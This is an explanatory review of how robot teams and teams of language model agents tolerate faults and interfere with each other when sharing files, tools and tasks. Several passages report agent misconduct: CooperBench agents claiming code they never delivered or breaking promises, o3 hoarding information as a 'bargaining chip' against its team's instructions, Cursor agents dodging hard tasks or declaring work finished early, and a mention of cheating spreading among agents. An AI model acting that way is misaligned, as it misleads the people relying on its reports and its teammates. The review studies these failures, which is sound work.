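A team that detects failures only by listening for messages can't tell a failed robot from one that is out of radio range. The team also overlooks a robot that keeps transmitting but has stopped making progress.

### Impatience and acquiescence

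*ALLIANCE* (Parker, 1998) describes a control system in which robots judge their teammates by results. Each robot regularly broadcasts what it is doing, but there is no planner, auctioneer or negotiation. For every task it can do, a robot keeps a number called its motivation, which starts at zero and rises over time. When the motivation passes a threshold, the robot starts the task. The motivation returns to zero if the robot's sensors indicate that the task is no longer needed, if the robot is busy with another task, if a teammate has just started this one, or if the robot has given up on it.

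Parker calls the rate at which a robot's motivation to do a task rises its impatience. The rate is high when nobody is doing the task and lower when a teammate reports doing it. Suppose a robot starts a task when its motivation reaches 60, and motivation rises by 2 per second for a neglected task and by 0.5 for one that a teammate has claimed. The robot then takes over a neglected task after 30 seconds and a claimed one after two minutes. Each teammate can reset a robot's motivation for a task only once. Otherwise, a failing robot that kept announcing the same task could prevent others from ever taking it over.

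Acquiescence is a robot's willingness to give up a task. A robot that has worked on a task for a set time without finishing it hands over to any teammate that has started the same task. After a second time limit, it gives up the task even if no teammate has taken over.

In Parker's example, robot A unloads boxes from a truck and robot B carries them to a conveyor belt. Dirt covers A's camera, so A finds no more boxes, but it keeps searching and reporting that it is unloading. B receives these reports but no boxes, so it eventually starts unloading the truck itself. A then gives up, and neither robot has to diagnose the fault.

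Parker tested the system on three real robots that had to find two mock waste spills, move them and report progress. When the researchers obstructed the robot searching for the spills, a teammate took over. When they removed a robot that was moving a spill, the robot that had been reporting progress replaced it, and the two remaining robots then had to interrupt their work to report.

Parker also proves that the team will complete its mission unless a robot fails. If one fails, the only tasks left undone are ones it was designed to do or ones that depend on it. The proof assumes that every task has at least one robot capable of doing it, that a working robot makes some progress whenever it attempts a task, and that robots never create extra work. Parker admits that the last assumption may not always hold. For example, robots that spill rubbish while emptying bins may have to clean a floor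 twice.

### Auctioning tasks again

An auctioneer can also judge robots by their progress, as the auctioneer in MURDOCH does before it renews a contract. This is harder in TraderBots because robots resell tasks, so the original seller may not know which robot now holds a task.

In *Robust Multirobot Coordination in Dynamic Environments*, Dias, Zinck and colleagues (2004) tested TraderBots on three real robots that had to visit a list of sites. A robot that detected a fault in its own laser or gyroscope sold the tasks it could no longer do, at a loss if necessary. With 23 sites to visit, such a fault raised the team's total travel from 121 to 140 metres, but the number of sites visited hardly changed.

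A dead robot can't sell its tasks, so its teammates have to notice that it is missing, check which tasks they sold to it and find out whether it resold them. In tests with seven sites, the researchers switched off one or two robots, and the remaining robots completed the missing robots' tasks. In one run, the researchers switched a robot back on, and it took on some of the unfinished work.

The team waited about 100 seconds before reassigning a silent robot's tasks. A shorter wait would save time when a robot had failed, but would make the team repeat work whenever a robot briefly lost contact. Dias and colleagues describe a case where waiting doesn't help. If only the operator's program has the full list of tasks, and that program loses contact with the whole team while a robot fails, no robot will do the failed robot's tasks. They suggest giving every robot the full list.

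### Auctions when messages get lost

Dias and colleagues also blocked a share of the messages between robots. These are averages over three runs with 23 sites:

| Messages lost | Total travel | Successful visits, including duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 121 metres | 21.0 |
| 20% | 140 metres | 24.0 |
| 40% | 153 metres | 24.7 |
| 50% | 149 metres | 24.0 |
| 60% | 162 metres | 25.3 |
| 80% | 151 metres | 22.3 |
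| 100% | 159 metres | 21.0 |

The robots still did their work when no messages arrived, because they already had tasks from an initial auction. At intermediate rates of message loss, they did some tasks twice, because if a robot accepted a task but its acknowledgement got lost, the seller kept the task as well.

A calculation shows why duplication is worst at intermediate rates of message loss. A sale takes four messages: announcement, bid, award and acknowledgement. If each arrives with probability p, the chance that only the last one gets lost is p³(1 − p). This chance is zero when every message arrives or none does, and peaks at about 11% when a quarter of messages get lost. Travel in the experiment peaked at a higher rate of loss, perhaps because the robots auctioned tasks repeatedly. But with only three runs per setting, the differences above 40% loss may be due to chance.

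The type of auction matters too. Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge (2020), in *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments*, compared six types in simulations and on real quadrotor aircraft. The simulations ranged from perfect communication to none, with messages lost either independently or in bursts. Many of the auctions performed similarly when every message arrived but deteriorated differently as losses increased, so the best choice depended on the quality of the link.

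When communication was poor, G-Prim and a repeated version of it did relatively well. G-Prim generalises an auction that builds a network of links outwards from the robots' positions. Parallel and combinatorial auctions performed identically when each target's value did not depend on the others. Auctions with several rounds generally worked better when the auctioneer repeated earlier results, which gave a robot that missed an award another chance to receive it.

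Poor communication can still affect teams that have no auctioneer. *Experimental Comparison of Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms Under Imperfect Communication* (Nayak, Yeotikar and colleagues, 2020) compares five simulated methods in which robots exchange bids or costs directly. When the robots knew where the targets were and had good links, bidding on whole lists of tasks generally resulted in the lowest maximum distance travelled by any one robot. When they also had to search for the targets and had poor links, bidding for one task at a time was usually preferable because it took fewer messages and, in some conditions, didn't significantly increase the distances.

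*Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms for Multi-Agent Systems With Very Low Communication* (Bapat, Bora and colleagues, 2022) covers teams whose messages almost never arrive. Each robot independently calculates the same division of tasks. As with the robot soccer teams described earlier, this depends on the robots starting from the same information.

### How one half-working robot can hold back a swarm

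A larger team should be safer if any one robot could do the whole job and the robots fail independently. If each robot fails with probability p, all N fail with probability p^N, so a team of three with p = 0.1 would fail on average once in a thousand missions. Winfield and Nembrini observe in *Safety in Numbers* that researchers often assert that swarms are robust but much less often support this with analysis.

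Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the belief on ten real robots that had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon. This task needs at least five robots and resembles the earlier light-seeking task, in which no single robot can locate the light. The robots stay together by turning towards their teammates' infrared signals.

A robot that has lost all power is only an obstacle. If its motors fail but its signals still work, it continues to attract its teammates and acts as an anchor. Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the rest of the group took to get away:

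| Failure | Average time to get away |
|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot fails completely | 387 seconds |
| Two robots fail completely | 453 seconds |
| One robot loses only its motors | 879 seconds |
| Two robots lose only their motors | 1,279 seconds, but only 6 of 10 groups reached the beacon |

They then modelled larger swarms, assuming that a swarm works as long as at least 90% of its robots do. The probability that at least k of N robots are still working after time t is:

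P = Σ C(N,i) × r^i × (1 − r)^(N−i), for i from k to N

Here r = e^(−t/M) is the chance that one robot is still working, M is the average time a robot runs before it fails, and C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N. They set M to eight hours, a figure from a two-year study of 13 robots. For t, they used the time a swarm needs to escape from an anchor, which they estimated at 87.9 seconds per robot. A larger swarm takes longer because it moves more slowly and has farther to go. Their formula gives these results:

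| Robots | Time to escape | Expected failures in that time | Failures the swarm can tolerate | Chance that it keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 100 | 147 minutes | 26 | 10 | Under 1% |

Doubling the size of a swarm doubles the number of failures it can tolerate but roughly quadruples the number expected, because twice as many robots have twice as long to fail. More reliable robots help a great deal. A swarm of 70 robots that run for 24 hours on average before failing would be about as reliable as a swarm of 20 that run for eight.

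The figures for large swarms are extrapolated from groups of ten, and the anchoring effect depends on robots following each other's signals. In a foraging team, a robot with failed motors would not attract its teammates, though it could still block a doorway. Bjerknes and Winfield don't show that every large team is fragile, but their counterexample refutes the belief that swarms are robust by default. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, also concludes that adding robots can't solve the problems caused by partial failures, and that a team must actively deal with its failed members.

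### Robots that send false information

Roboticists call a robot Byzantine, a term from distributed computing, if a fault or malice makes it depart from its intended behaviour. Research on collective decisions has usually assumed that robots are honest, but a single intruder can easily affect the whole team's decision, as *Partition-Tolerant and Byzantine-Tolerant Decision-Making for Distributed Robotic Systems* (2022) points out.

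One defence is to make robots pay to contribute. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, describe such a scheme by Strobel and colleagues. Robots estimate what share of a floor is white and record their estimates on a blockchain, a shared record that every robot stores and none can alter alone. A robot deposits tokens to submit an estimate. It earns tokens if the estimate is within 0.10 of the swarm's average and nothing if it isn't, so a robot that keeps submitting estimates far from the average eventually runs out of tokens.

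Zakir and colleagues simulated this scheme with robots joining during the task, a situation it was not designed for. The scheme still worked when robots that always reported 0% joined a healthy swarm one at a time. It failed when half of the original eight robots were Byzantine, because they pulled the average towards zero and the scheme then rejected honest estimates of 25% as outliers. It also failed against robots that reported 0.09 below the current average, because each report was close enough to earn tokens, so together they lowered the average.

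Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Swarm Oracle*, use a voting rule that tolerates attackers as long as they hold no more than a third of the tokens. A robot deposits a fixed share of its tokens with each report, and a decision requires two-thirds of the deposits that the whole team could make. Suppose 12 robots have equal tokens and four are attackers. A decision then takes eight votes:

- If it took nine, the attackers could block every decision by not voting.
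- If it took seven, four attackers could outvote three honest robots.
- With eight, the attackers can at most tie, and the honest robots can decide without them.

After each decision, robots in the minority lose their deposits to the majority, which also receives new tokens. Attackers and inactive robots therefore lose influence over time.

The researchers tested the rule on 12 real robots that had to agree on the colour of a landmark. In 160 of the 200 trials, one to four robots colluded to report the wrong landmark, withhold votes or both, or to block their teammates' cameras. The team rejected every proposal based on an attacker's false report, as well as two that came from honest robots' noisy readings.

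This protection requires several robots to collect the same information, and the team can't decide until enough of them have reported. Honest robots may also seem to be sending false information. In the simulations by Zakir and colleagues, the white tiles were in clusters, so honest robots in different places got very different readings.

In one method, robots submit lists of suspects, and any robot named on at least half of the lists has to leave. Newcomers can't vote until they have contributed a set number of valid estimates. When that number was ten instead of one, the swarm expelled fewer honest robots. But dishonest robots whose estimates stayed close to the average remained hard to detect, and in one experiment they still made up about a third of the swarm.

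### What the robots could not do

Parker assumes that robots "do not lie and are not intentionally adversarial", and Dias and colleagues also leave out adversaries. The work on Byzantine robots drops this assumption but still assumes that messages have limited effects. A false message could change a robot's estimate, its vote or its choice among tasks its programmers had defined. As with the puck collectors, it could not give the robot a new goal or a new reading of its instructions. Robots gained new permissions only through fixed rules, as when newcomers earned the right to vote.

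The protection holds only while attackers control no more than a third of the tokens. In the experiments, no message from a teammate turned an honest robot into an attacker. If attackers could persuade honest teammates to join them, as when cheating spreads among language model agents, a team could start below the one-third limit and cross it during the job.

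## What do language model agents collide over when they share files and tools?

Language model agents that share a repository, a test machine or an account with a model provider can damage each other's work even when they all follow their instructions. Most clashes between agents don't involve a faulty or dishonest agent.

Some of this damage is hard to detect. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists four types of interference from earlier research on merging code. Textual interference is what git reports as a merge conflict. Syntactic interference produces a file that isn't valid code, build interference produces a program that won't compile, and semantic interference produces a program that runs but does the wrong thing. Git compares only text, so the team has to find the other three types by compiling and testing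 the merged code.

### Five kinds of clash

The most obvious collision happens when two agents edit the same file. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of 14 developers who run several agents at once, 11 divided their code and tasks to keep the agents' work separate. One developer found that when agents' work overlapped, reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

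Agents also duplicate each other's work. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of agents to add related features to a program. In one pair, an agent was writing a pattern to recognise GUIDs, a type of identifier, and warned its teammate not to add one, but the teammate did anyway. The merged program kept the teammate's pattern, which left out the curly braces around the identifier, and failed its tests.

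Another pair of agents came into conflict because one was working from outdated code. Its teammate had replaced a function that edited a single file with one that edited several, and had announced the change. But the first agent couldn't see the new version and kept writing code for the old one. After the merge, the program treated a list of files as a single file name and couldn't find a file with that name.

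Locks can prevent duplicated work, but an agent that crashes while holding one may block a task indefinitely. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) describes a system that cancels a crashed agent's claim after 120 seconds, much as MURDOCH gave robots contracts for a limited time.

Agents can also exhaust a service or machine they share. Pugachev lists throttling, a provider's temporary limit on requests, among the causes of runs with unusual completion times. Such runs were about equally common whether agents worked in parallel or in sequence, so competition between agents may not have caused them. The cause was clearer at Cursor, where hundreds of agents compiled code at the same time on one machine and its disk couldn't keep up, as Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

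### Sixteen agents and one bug

The agents in Carlini's compiler project worked well in parallel as long as they had many separate problems to solve. At first, many tests failed for different reasons, so each agent could pick a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

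The next goal was to compile the Linux kernel. This was one large task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it separately, and then overwrote the other agents' changes. Carlini found that having 16 agents no longer helped. Locks on task names help little when every open task leads to the same bug.

Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to split the work. In each test, GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler compiled the rest. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files that the agents' compiler had compiled. If it failed, an agent could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. This let the agents find and fix different bugs in different files in parallel. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

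The change resembles the experiment in which Rosenfeld and colleagues removed the robots' home area. The team stayed the same size, but its members no longer all had to get past the same point. Carlini didn't measure output before and after the change, so the comparison is only qualitative. The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines and can build a working kernel for three types of processor. The agents often rewrote functions that already existed elsewhere in the project, and Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates.

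### From locks to planners at Cursor

In Cursor's first team, agents of equal status claimed tasks through a shared file, and an agent had to hold a lock to change it. According to Lin, a team of 20 agents produced only as much as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting. In a second post, Lin gives the figure as one to three.

If each task takes an agent an hour, and the agent holds the lock for 20 minutes of it, the team can finish at most three tasks an hour, however many members it has. An output equal to that of two or three agents therefore implies that each agent held the lock for between a third and half of its working time, assuming nothing else slowed the team. Updating a line in a file should take far less time. Lin reports that agents held locks for too long, forgot to release them, tried to take locks they already had, and changed the file without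 a lock. Lin adds that more detailed instructions didn't help.

Lin then tried optimistic concurrency control, a method from databases. Agents could read the file freely, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the overhead, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, since no agent was responsible for the hard problems or the project as a whole. Counting collisions would miss this loss, as it did with Rosenfeld and colleagues' cautious robots.

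The next designs separated planning from coding. In one, a planner wrote the plan, an executor gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to start another round. Each round lasted until the slowest worker finished. Lin then had the executor do the planning too, but with so many duties it sometimes paused at random or declared the job finished too early. In the final version, planners write no code and can appoint other planners for parts of the job. Workers use their own copies of the repository, don't talk to each other, and send a report to the planner when they finish.

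Lin also removed two bottlenecks. The first was an integrator agent that checked and merged all the work. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Lin removed it and let them merge their own changes. The second was a rule that every commit had to be free of errors. One small mistake could stop the whole team, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Without the rule, the code always contained a few errors, but their number stayed roughly constant.

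This team spent a week building a web browser and peaked at about 1,000 commits per hour. Lin told Willison in an interview that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak.

### A version control system for agents

Git then became a bottleneck because its coarse locks reserve a large part of a repository even when an agent needs only a small part. That is fine for one developer, but Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, calls it unworkable for hundreds of agents. Cursor therefore wrote its own version control system, which peaks at about 1,000 commits per second.

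The new system also has a neutral agent merge conflicting changes. Lin wrote in the first post that workers could handle conflicts themselves, but according to this later post, they are bad at it and tend to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. If a file grows so large that many agents keep colliding in it, a worker can flag it, and the system blocks further commits until another agent has split the file. Planners record design decisions in shared documents so that two of them don't settle the same question differently.

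Cursor compared its old and new systems by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. These are the results with the model Grok 4.5:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Just under 2 hours, then paused | 4 hours |
| Commits in about 2 hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts in the whole run | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
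| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

Under the old system, 1,173 agents worked on the worst file. Planners duplicated each other's work, so three of the 54 packages were for SQL, a database query language. The new system passed 80% of a hidden test set within four hours.

Conflicts fell less per commit than in total. The old system had about one conflict per commit. If the new one kept up its early pace, it made around 2,000 commits in four hours, with up to one conflict for every two commits. Most of the improvement therefore came from making far fewer commits, as many of the old system's commits had been wasted work. The speed of the new version control system can't explain the improvement, because this run averaged only about eight commits per minute. Better planning is a more likely cause, but Cursor changed many things at once and didn't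 test them separately.

### Two agents against one

CooperBench allows a more controlled comparison. Khatua and colleagues wrote 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task consists of two compatible features that affect overlapping code. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. In 77% of the tasks, the researchers' own solutions to the two features conflict when merged.

Each agent had one feature to add, a separate copy of the code and up to 100 actions. It could message its teammate at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, they also gave both features to a single agent. These success rates follow from the paper's counts:

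| Model | One agent adds both features | Two agents add one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

Pairs did worse with every model. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

Agents spent up to 20% of their actions on messages, but messaging didn't raise their success rate. Averaged over the five models, 17.1% of pairs succeeded with messaging and 17.6% without it. Messages did reduce merge conflicts. Pairs that shared a plan in the first turn had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for pairs that didn't.

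Messages made no difference to success partly because software could resolve many of the same conflicts. When an ordinary merge failed, the researchers tried keeping both agents' lines, then used a small language model to clean up trivial conflicts. Pairs with messages did better when only ordinary merges were counted, at 10.7% against 8.6%, but the automatic repairs erased that advantage.

Many of the remaining failures were disagreements about what the code should do. In one task, both agents had to add an option to the same function in Jinja, a library for generating web pages. They exchanged ten messages with more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. One agent set an option's default value to False, its teammate reported it as True, and neither noticed the difference.

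Khatua and colleagues also reviewed 50 failed runs by hand. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly announced its work but its teammate acted as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26%, communication broke down, for example when an agent didn't answer a question. The models tested date from 2025, so current ones would probably succeed more often. But Cursor's old system produced its 70,000 conflicts with a newer model, so better models alone don't eliminate the problem.

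### One document that everyone edits

Pugachev's CodeCRDT removes merging as a separate step. All the agents write in one document at the same time, as people do in an online word processor. The document is a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), which combines simultaneous edits by a fixed rule so that every copy ends up identical. One agent writes an outline of the program with gaps for the others to fill. To claim a gap, an agent goes through three steps:

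1. It writes its name next to the gap.
2. It waits 50 milliseconds for the edit to reach every copy.
3. It reads the name again and starts work only if the name is still its own.

If two agents claim the same gap, the fixed rule keeps one name, so only one agent should start. This works only if the edits arrive during the wait. Pugachev gives a median delay of 50 milliseconds in one place and under 10 milliseconds in another. With a 50-millisecond delay, two agents could sometimes both start on the same gap.

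Pugachev compared agents working in parallel, up to five at a time, with agents working in sequence. Each version built six small web applications 50 times, for a total of 600 runs:

| Application | Time in sequence | Time in parallel | Change in amount of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45 seconds | 36 seconds | −11% |
| Registration form | 56 seconds | 52 seconds | +10% |
| Text editor | 69 seconds | 64 seconds | −12% |
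| Timer | 56 seconds | 76 seconds | +82% |
| Dashboard | 64 seconds | 83 seconds | +98% |
| Algorithm visualiser | 66 seconds | 93 seconds | +189% |

Working in parallel saved up to 21% of the time on some applications and added up to 39% on others. The three that took longer also ended up with far more code. Pugachev notes that the parallel agents took less time per character in five of the six applications, and concludes that the extra code caused most of the delay, rather than poor coordination. This conclusion depends on what the extra code does. Pugachev attributes much of it to optimisations and safety checks, but if two agents write the same helper function, the duplicate counts as output when measuring speed per character, even though it reflects poor coordination.

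No run in Pugachev's study had a merge failure, but the agents wrote code that didn't fit together, such as two declarations of the same variable. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimates that 5–10% had semantic conflicts, but also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. An overall rate can't be lower than the rates for both groups, so these figures must measure different things or contain an error. The results still suggest that a CRDT prevents textual conflicts but not semantic ones.

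### What share of failures arises between agents?

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied failures in agent teams more broadly. They defined 14 types of failure in three groups and used a language model to label records of teams at work. In the April 2025 version of the paper, 42% of failures came from how the designer had specified the system or task, 37% from misalignment between agents, and 21% from poor checking of results. In the latest version, which Buteau summarises in *multi agent systems fail like organizations*, misalignment between agents accounts for 32%.

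But not all of these failures require a teammate. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same taxonomy and gives percentages for each type that add up to the same 32%. The largest, at 13%, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which can also happen to an agent working alone. Withholding information and ignoring a teammate's input do require a teammate, and together they account for less than 3%.

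The taxonomy also barely covers clashes over shared state. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a program that checks for one type of clash and found none in 600 of Cemri and colleagues' records. This is partly to be expected because some of the teams in their study, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, pass work from one agent to the next. Agents that take turns can still misunderstand each other, but they don't edit the same file at the same time. The figure of about a third is therefore not an estimate of interference in teams like Cursor's or Carlini's.

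### What separate workspaces prevent

Many programming tools give each agent a git worktree, a separate working copy of the files on its own branch. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) tested how much this helps. A manager agent divided each job among several worker agents. In one version, the workers had separate worktrees, and any worker whose changes caused a merge conflict had to resolve it. In the other, they shared one workspace, and the manager told them to stay out of each other's files.

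On tasks that involved writing Python libraries, a single agent scored 53.1, workers in a shared workspace 56.1 and workers in separate worktrees 59.1. On tasks that involved reproducing research papers, the same three setups scored 57.2, 55.5 and 63.3. The libraries came with a clear file structure, so the manager could divide the work even in a shared workspace. For the research papers, the manager had to work out the structure itself, and the team with a shared workspace did worse than one agent.

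But a separate copy prevents only some kinds of clash:

| Clash | Effect of giving each agent its own copy |
|---|---|
| An agent overwrites a teammate's unfinished edits | Prevents it |
| A test fails because of a teammate's unfinished edits | Prevents it |
| Two agents change the same lines | Postpones it to merging |
| An agent writes code for an outdated function | Postpones its discovery to merging or testing |
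| Two agents do the same task | Doesn't prevent it and may hide it for longer |
| Agents wait for a lock on the task list | No effect |
| Agents use up a shared rate limit | No effect |
| Agents overload a shared disk | Can make it worse, because each agent compiles its own copy |

Separate copies can also make agents' claims harder to check. In one CooperBench run, an agent reported that it had added some code, and its teammate relied on this. The code was missing after the merge, and the teammate couldn't have found out earlier because it had no access to the other branch.

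Worktrees aren't completely separate. They share the repository's underlying git data, and if a user permanently approves a command in one worktree, the approval usually applies in all of them (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026). *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a tool that gives every task its own worktree but must lock the repository while it merges, so finished tasks may have to queue.

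A team can look for conflicts before the work starts. In *Claim Plane* (2026), each agent declares what it plans to change, and a program checks these plans for conflicts before it allows any edits. This can save the tokens that agents would otherwise use on code they can't merge. But agents often discover that they need to change more than they expected, so the program has to check again whenever a plan grows.

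### Counting the time and tokens

The robot researchers' measure of interference can also apply to agents if it includes tokens as well as time. None of these studies fully recorded waiting, avoidance and repairs, but several recorded part of this.

Waiting caused the largest measured loss. Twenty agents at Cursor did the work of two or three, losing 85% to 90% of their capacity, mostly because they were waiting for the lock. They lost more time than tokens, because a waiting agent generates little text unless it keeps checking the lock.

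CooperBench agents used up to 20% of their actions for messages, which is the best figure for how much effort goes into avoiding collisions. That figure doesn't include the hard tasks that Cursor's agents avoided, which may have been a larger loss.

Geng and Neubig's comparison gives a rough idea of how much extra work repairs take. Teams with a shared workspace took 7% more steps on the Python libraries than teams with separate worktrees, and 13% more on the research papers, yet scored lower on both. Separate worktrees have drawbacks too, because the manager merges finished work one piece at a time. On the Python libraries, the team with worktrees cost about four times as much as a single agent and took more than twice as long, though some of that increase came from planning and testing rather than interference.

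The robot measure doesn't capture duplicated work well. Avoidance is visible while it happens, but an agent writing a function that its teammate has already written looks fully productive. With Fable 5 as the planner, Cursor's old and new systems both eventually passed every SQLite test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. In a log of waiting, avoidance and repairs, the time spent writing most of those extra lines would count as useful work.

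## Does adding language model agents stop helping, as it does with robots?

Each robot that Rosenfeld and colleagues added to a team brought its own gripper and battery. Adding a language model agent increases a team's capacity only if the operator also pays for more tokens. Some experiments keep the total number of tokens fixed, so each new agent leaves fewer for the others. This is like dividing one battery among a growing number of robots.

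A fixed budget can make a team look inefficient even if its members never interfere with each other. If a job has a budget of 1 million tokens and every agent must read 50,000 tokens of instructions and code before starting, a single agent has 950,000 tokens left for the work. Ten agents that split the budget equally have 50,000 left each, or 500,000 in total.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) cites such a comparison by Tran and Kiela, in which single agents beat teams with the same budget on questions that take several steps of reasoning. The experiments below are closer to the robot experiments because the number of tokens grew with the team. They differ from one another in whether the job grew too and whether the researchers measured speed, output or answer quality.

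### Speed on a fixed job

Mieczkowski and colleagues kept the job the same and gave it to teams of one to five agents. It consisted of 20 programming subtasks, such as the parts of a mathematics library. All the members of a team used the same model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The researchers compared completion times with Amdahl's law, which is the Universal Scalability Law without coherency delay. The contention parameter a is then 1 − p, where p is the share of the job that can run in parallel. They varied p by making some subtasks depend on others:

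| Version of the job | Independent subtasks | p | Greatest speed-up with five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 18 of 20 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Mixed | 10 of 20 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Highly serial | 4 of 20 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

In one experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues assigned the subtasks in advance. Teams gained most on highly parallel jobs and hardly anything on highly serial ones, as the law predicts. The typical speed-up on the parallel jobs was still only about 2.2, significantly below the limit, although teams of Claude agents were not significantly below it.

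This is modest support for Amdahl's law, because the law sets an upper limit and any result below that limit is consistent with it. The law also can't produce a critical team size, because it leaves out coordination overhead.

When agents chose their own subtasks, the median team took about 14% longer than a single agent, a speed-up of 0.88. The median speed-up for teams with assigned subtasks was 1.36. Agents in the self-organised teams edited the same file at once, overwrote teammates' earlier work and started subtasks before teammates had finished the work those subtasks depended on. These teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned subtasks. Larger self-organised teams used more tokens than smaller ones but weren't significantly faster.

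This overhead was large by the standard of the Universal Scalability Law, under which a team is slower than one member only if a + bN is greater than 1. With the values used earlier for illustration (a = 0.05 and b = 0.005), that would take more than 190 members, but these teams had at most five. Mieczkowski and colleagues leave testing the law to future work, so they don't estimate a or b for agents.

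Even teams with assigned subtasks could be expensive. On highly serial jobs, they used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent for a speed-up of 1.13, or about 12% less time.

Wu and colleagues also kept the job fixed. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight. They call this the optimal team size, but total tokens rose with every increase in team size. For example, if four agents use 100,000 tokens and eight use 160,000, the average falls from 25,000 to 20,000 while the total rises by 60%. Wu and colleagues didn't report quality or time for this experiment, so it's unclear whether the larger teams built better applications or finished sooner.

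### Twice the agents and twice the tasks

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) counted completed tasks, much as Rosenfeld and colleagues counted delivered pucks. In their simulated company, each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four of 100 pieces of information. Teammates hold most of the pieces, and a public directory lists who has which. An agent can request a piece, send a copy of one it holds, and submit a task once it has all four. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece, and every agent has instructions to maximise the team's total revenue.

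With perfect cooperation, an agent requests the pieces for a task in one round and submits the task in the next. Ten agents with two tasks each at a time can therefore complete about 200 tasks in 20 rounds, and 20 agents can complete about 400. The available work grows with the team, so extra agents never run out of tasks.

Yadav and colleagues report that doubling the team from 10 to 20 cut GPT-5-mini's "pipeline efficiency" from 95.1% to 30.3%. They define this as the share of tasks that agents submit once they hold all the required pieces. But the two percentages appear to measure different things. All eight of the efficiency figures for 20 agents equal the number of completed tasks divided by 400. For GPT-5-mini, that is 121.4 out of 400. Calculated the same way, the figure for ten agents is 37.6%, so the drop is much smaller, and the team's output actually rose:

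| Model | Tasks with 10 agents | Tasks with 20 agents | Change in output | Share of maximum (10 agents, then 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 292.6 | +82% | 81%, 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 203.6 | +54% | 66%, 51% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 187.0 | +82% | 51%, 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4 | 81.6 | −3% | 42%, 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.2 | 121.4 | +61% | 38%, 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 108.4 | +74% | 31%, 27% |
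| o3 | 34.4 | 73.4 | +113% | 17%, 18% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 27.0 | +129% | 6%, 7% |

In most of these teams, adding agents kept raising output, but by less each time. Only DeepSeek-R1's output failed to rise, and its results varied so much between runs that the small drop may be due to chance. Rosenfeld and colleagues found a similar pattern in their robot experiment without a home area. The language model agents had no single place or file that they all needed to reach, and an agent that shared a piece of information still had it.

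Larger teams did need more messages per task. Even with perfect cooperation, the number rose from 7.7 to 11.5 when the team doubled. With GPT-5-mini, it rose from 10.6 to 14.3, and the whole team's total rose from about 800 messages to about 1,700.

A larger problem was that some agents didn't share what they knew. Yadav and colleagues showed this in teams of ten by automating one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, GPT-5-mini reached 95% of the maximum. When software made the requests and the agents decided whether to answer, it reached 19%. The reasoning that o3 generated before acting described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the agents had nothing to bargain for.

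Better instructions helped more than doubling the number of agents. Yadav and colleagues told ten GPT-5-mini agents to request everything they needed, send whatever teammates requested, and submit tasks immediately. These instructions raised output from 79 to 157 tasks, while 20 agents without them completed 121.

### Reading what everyone else has written

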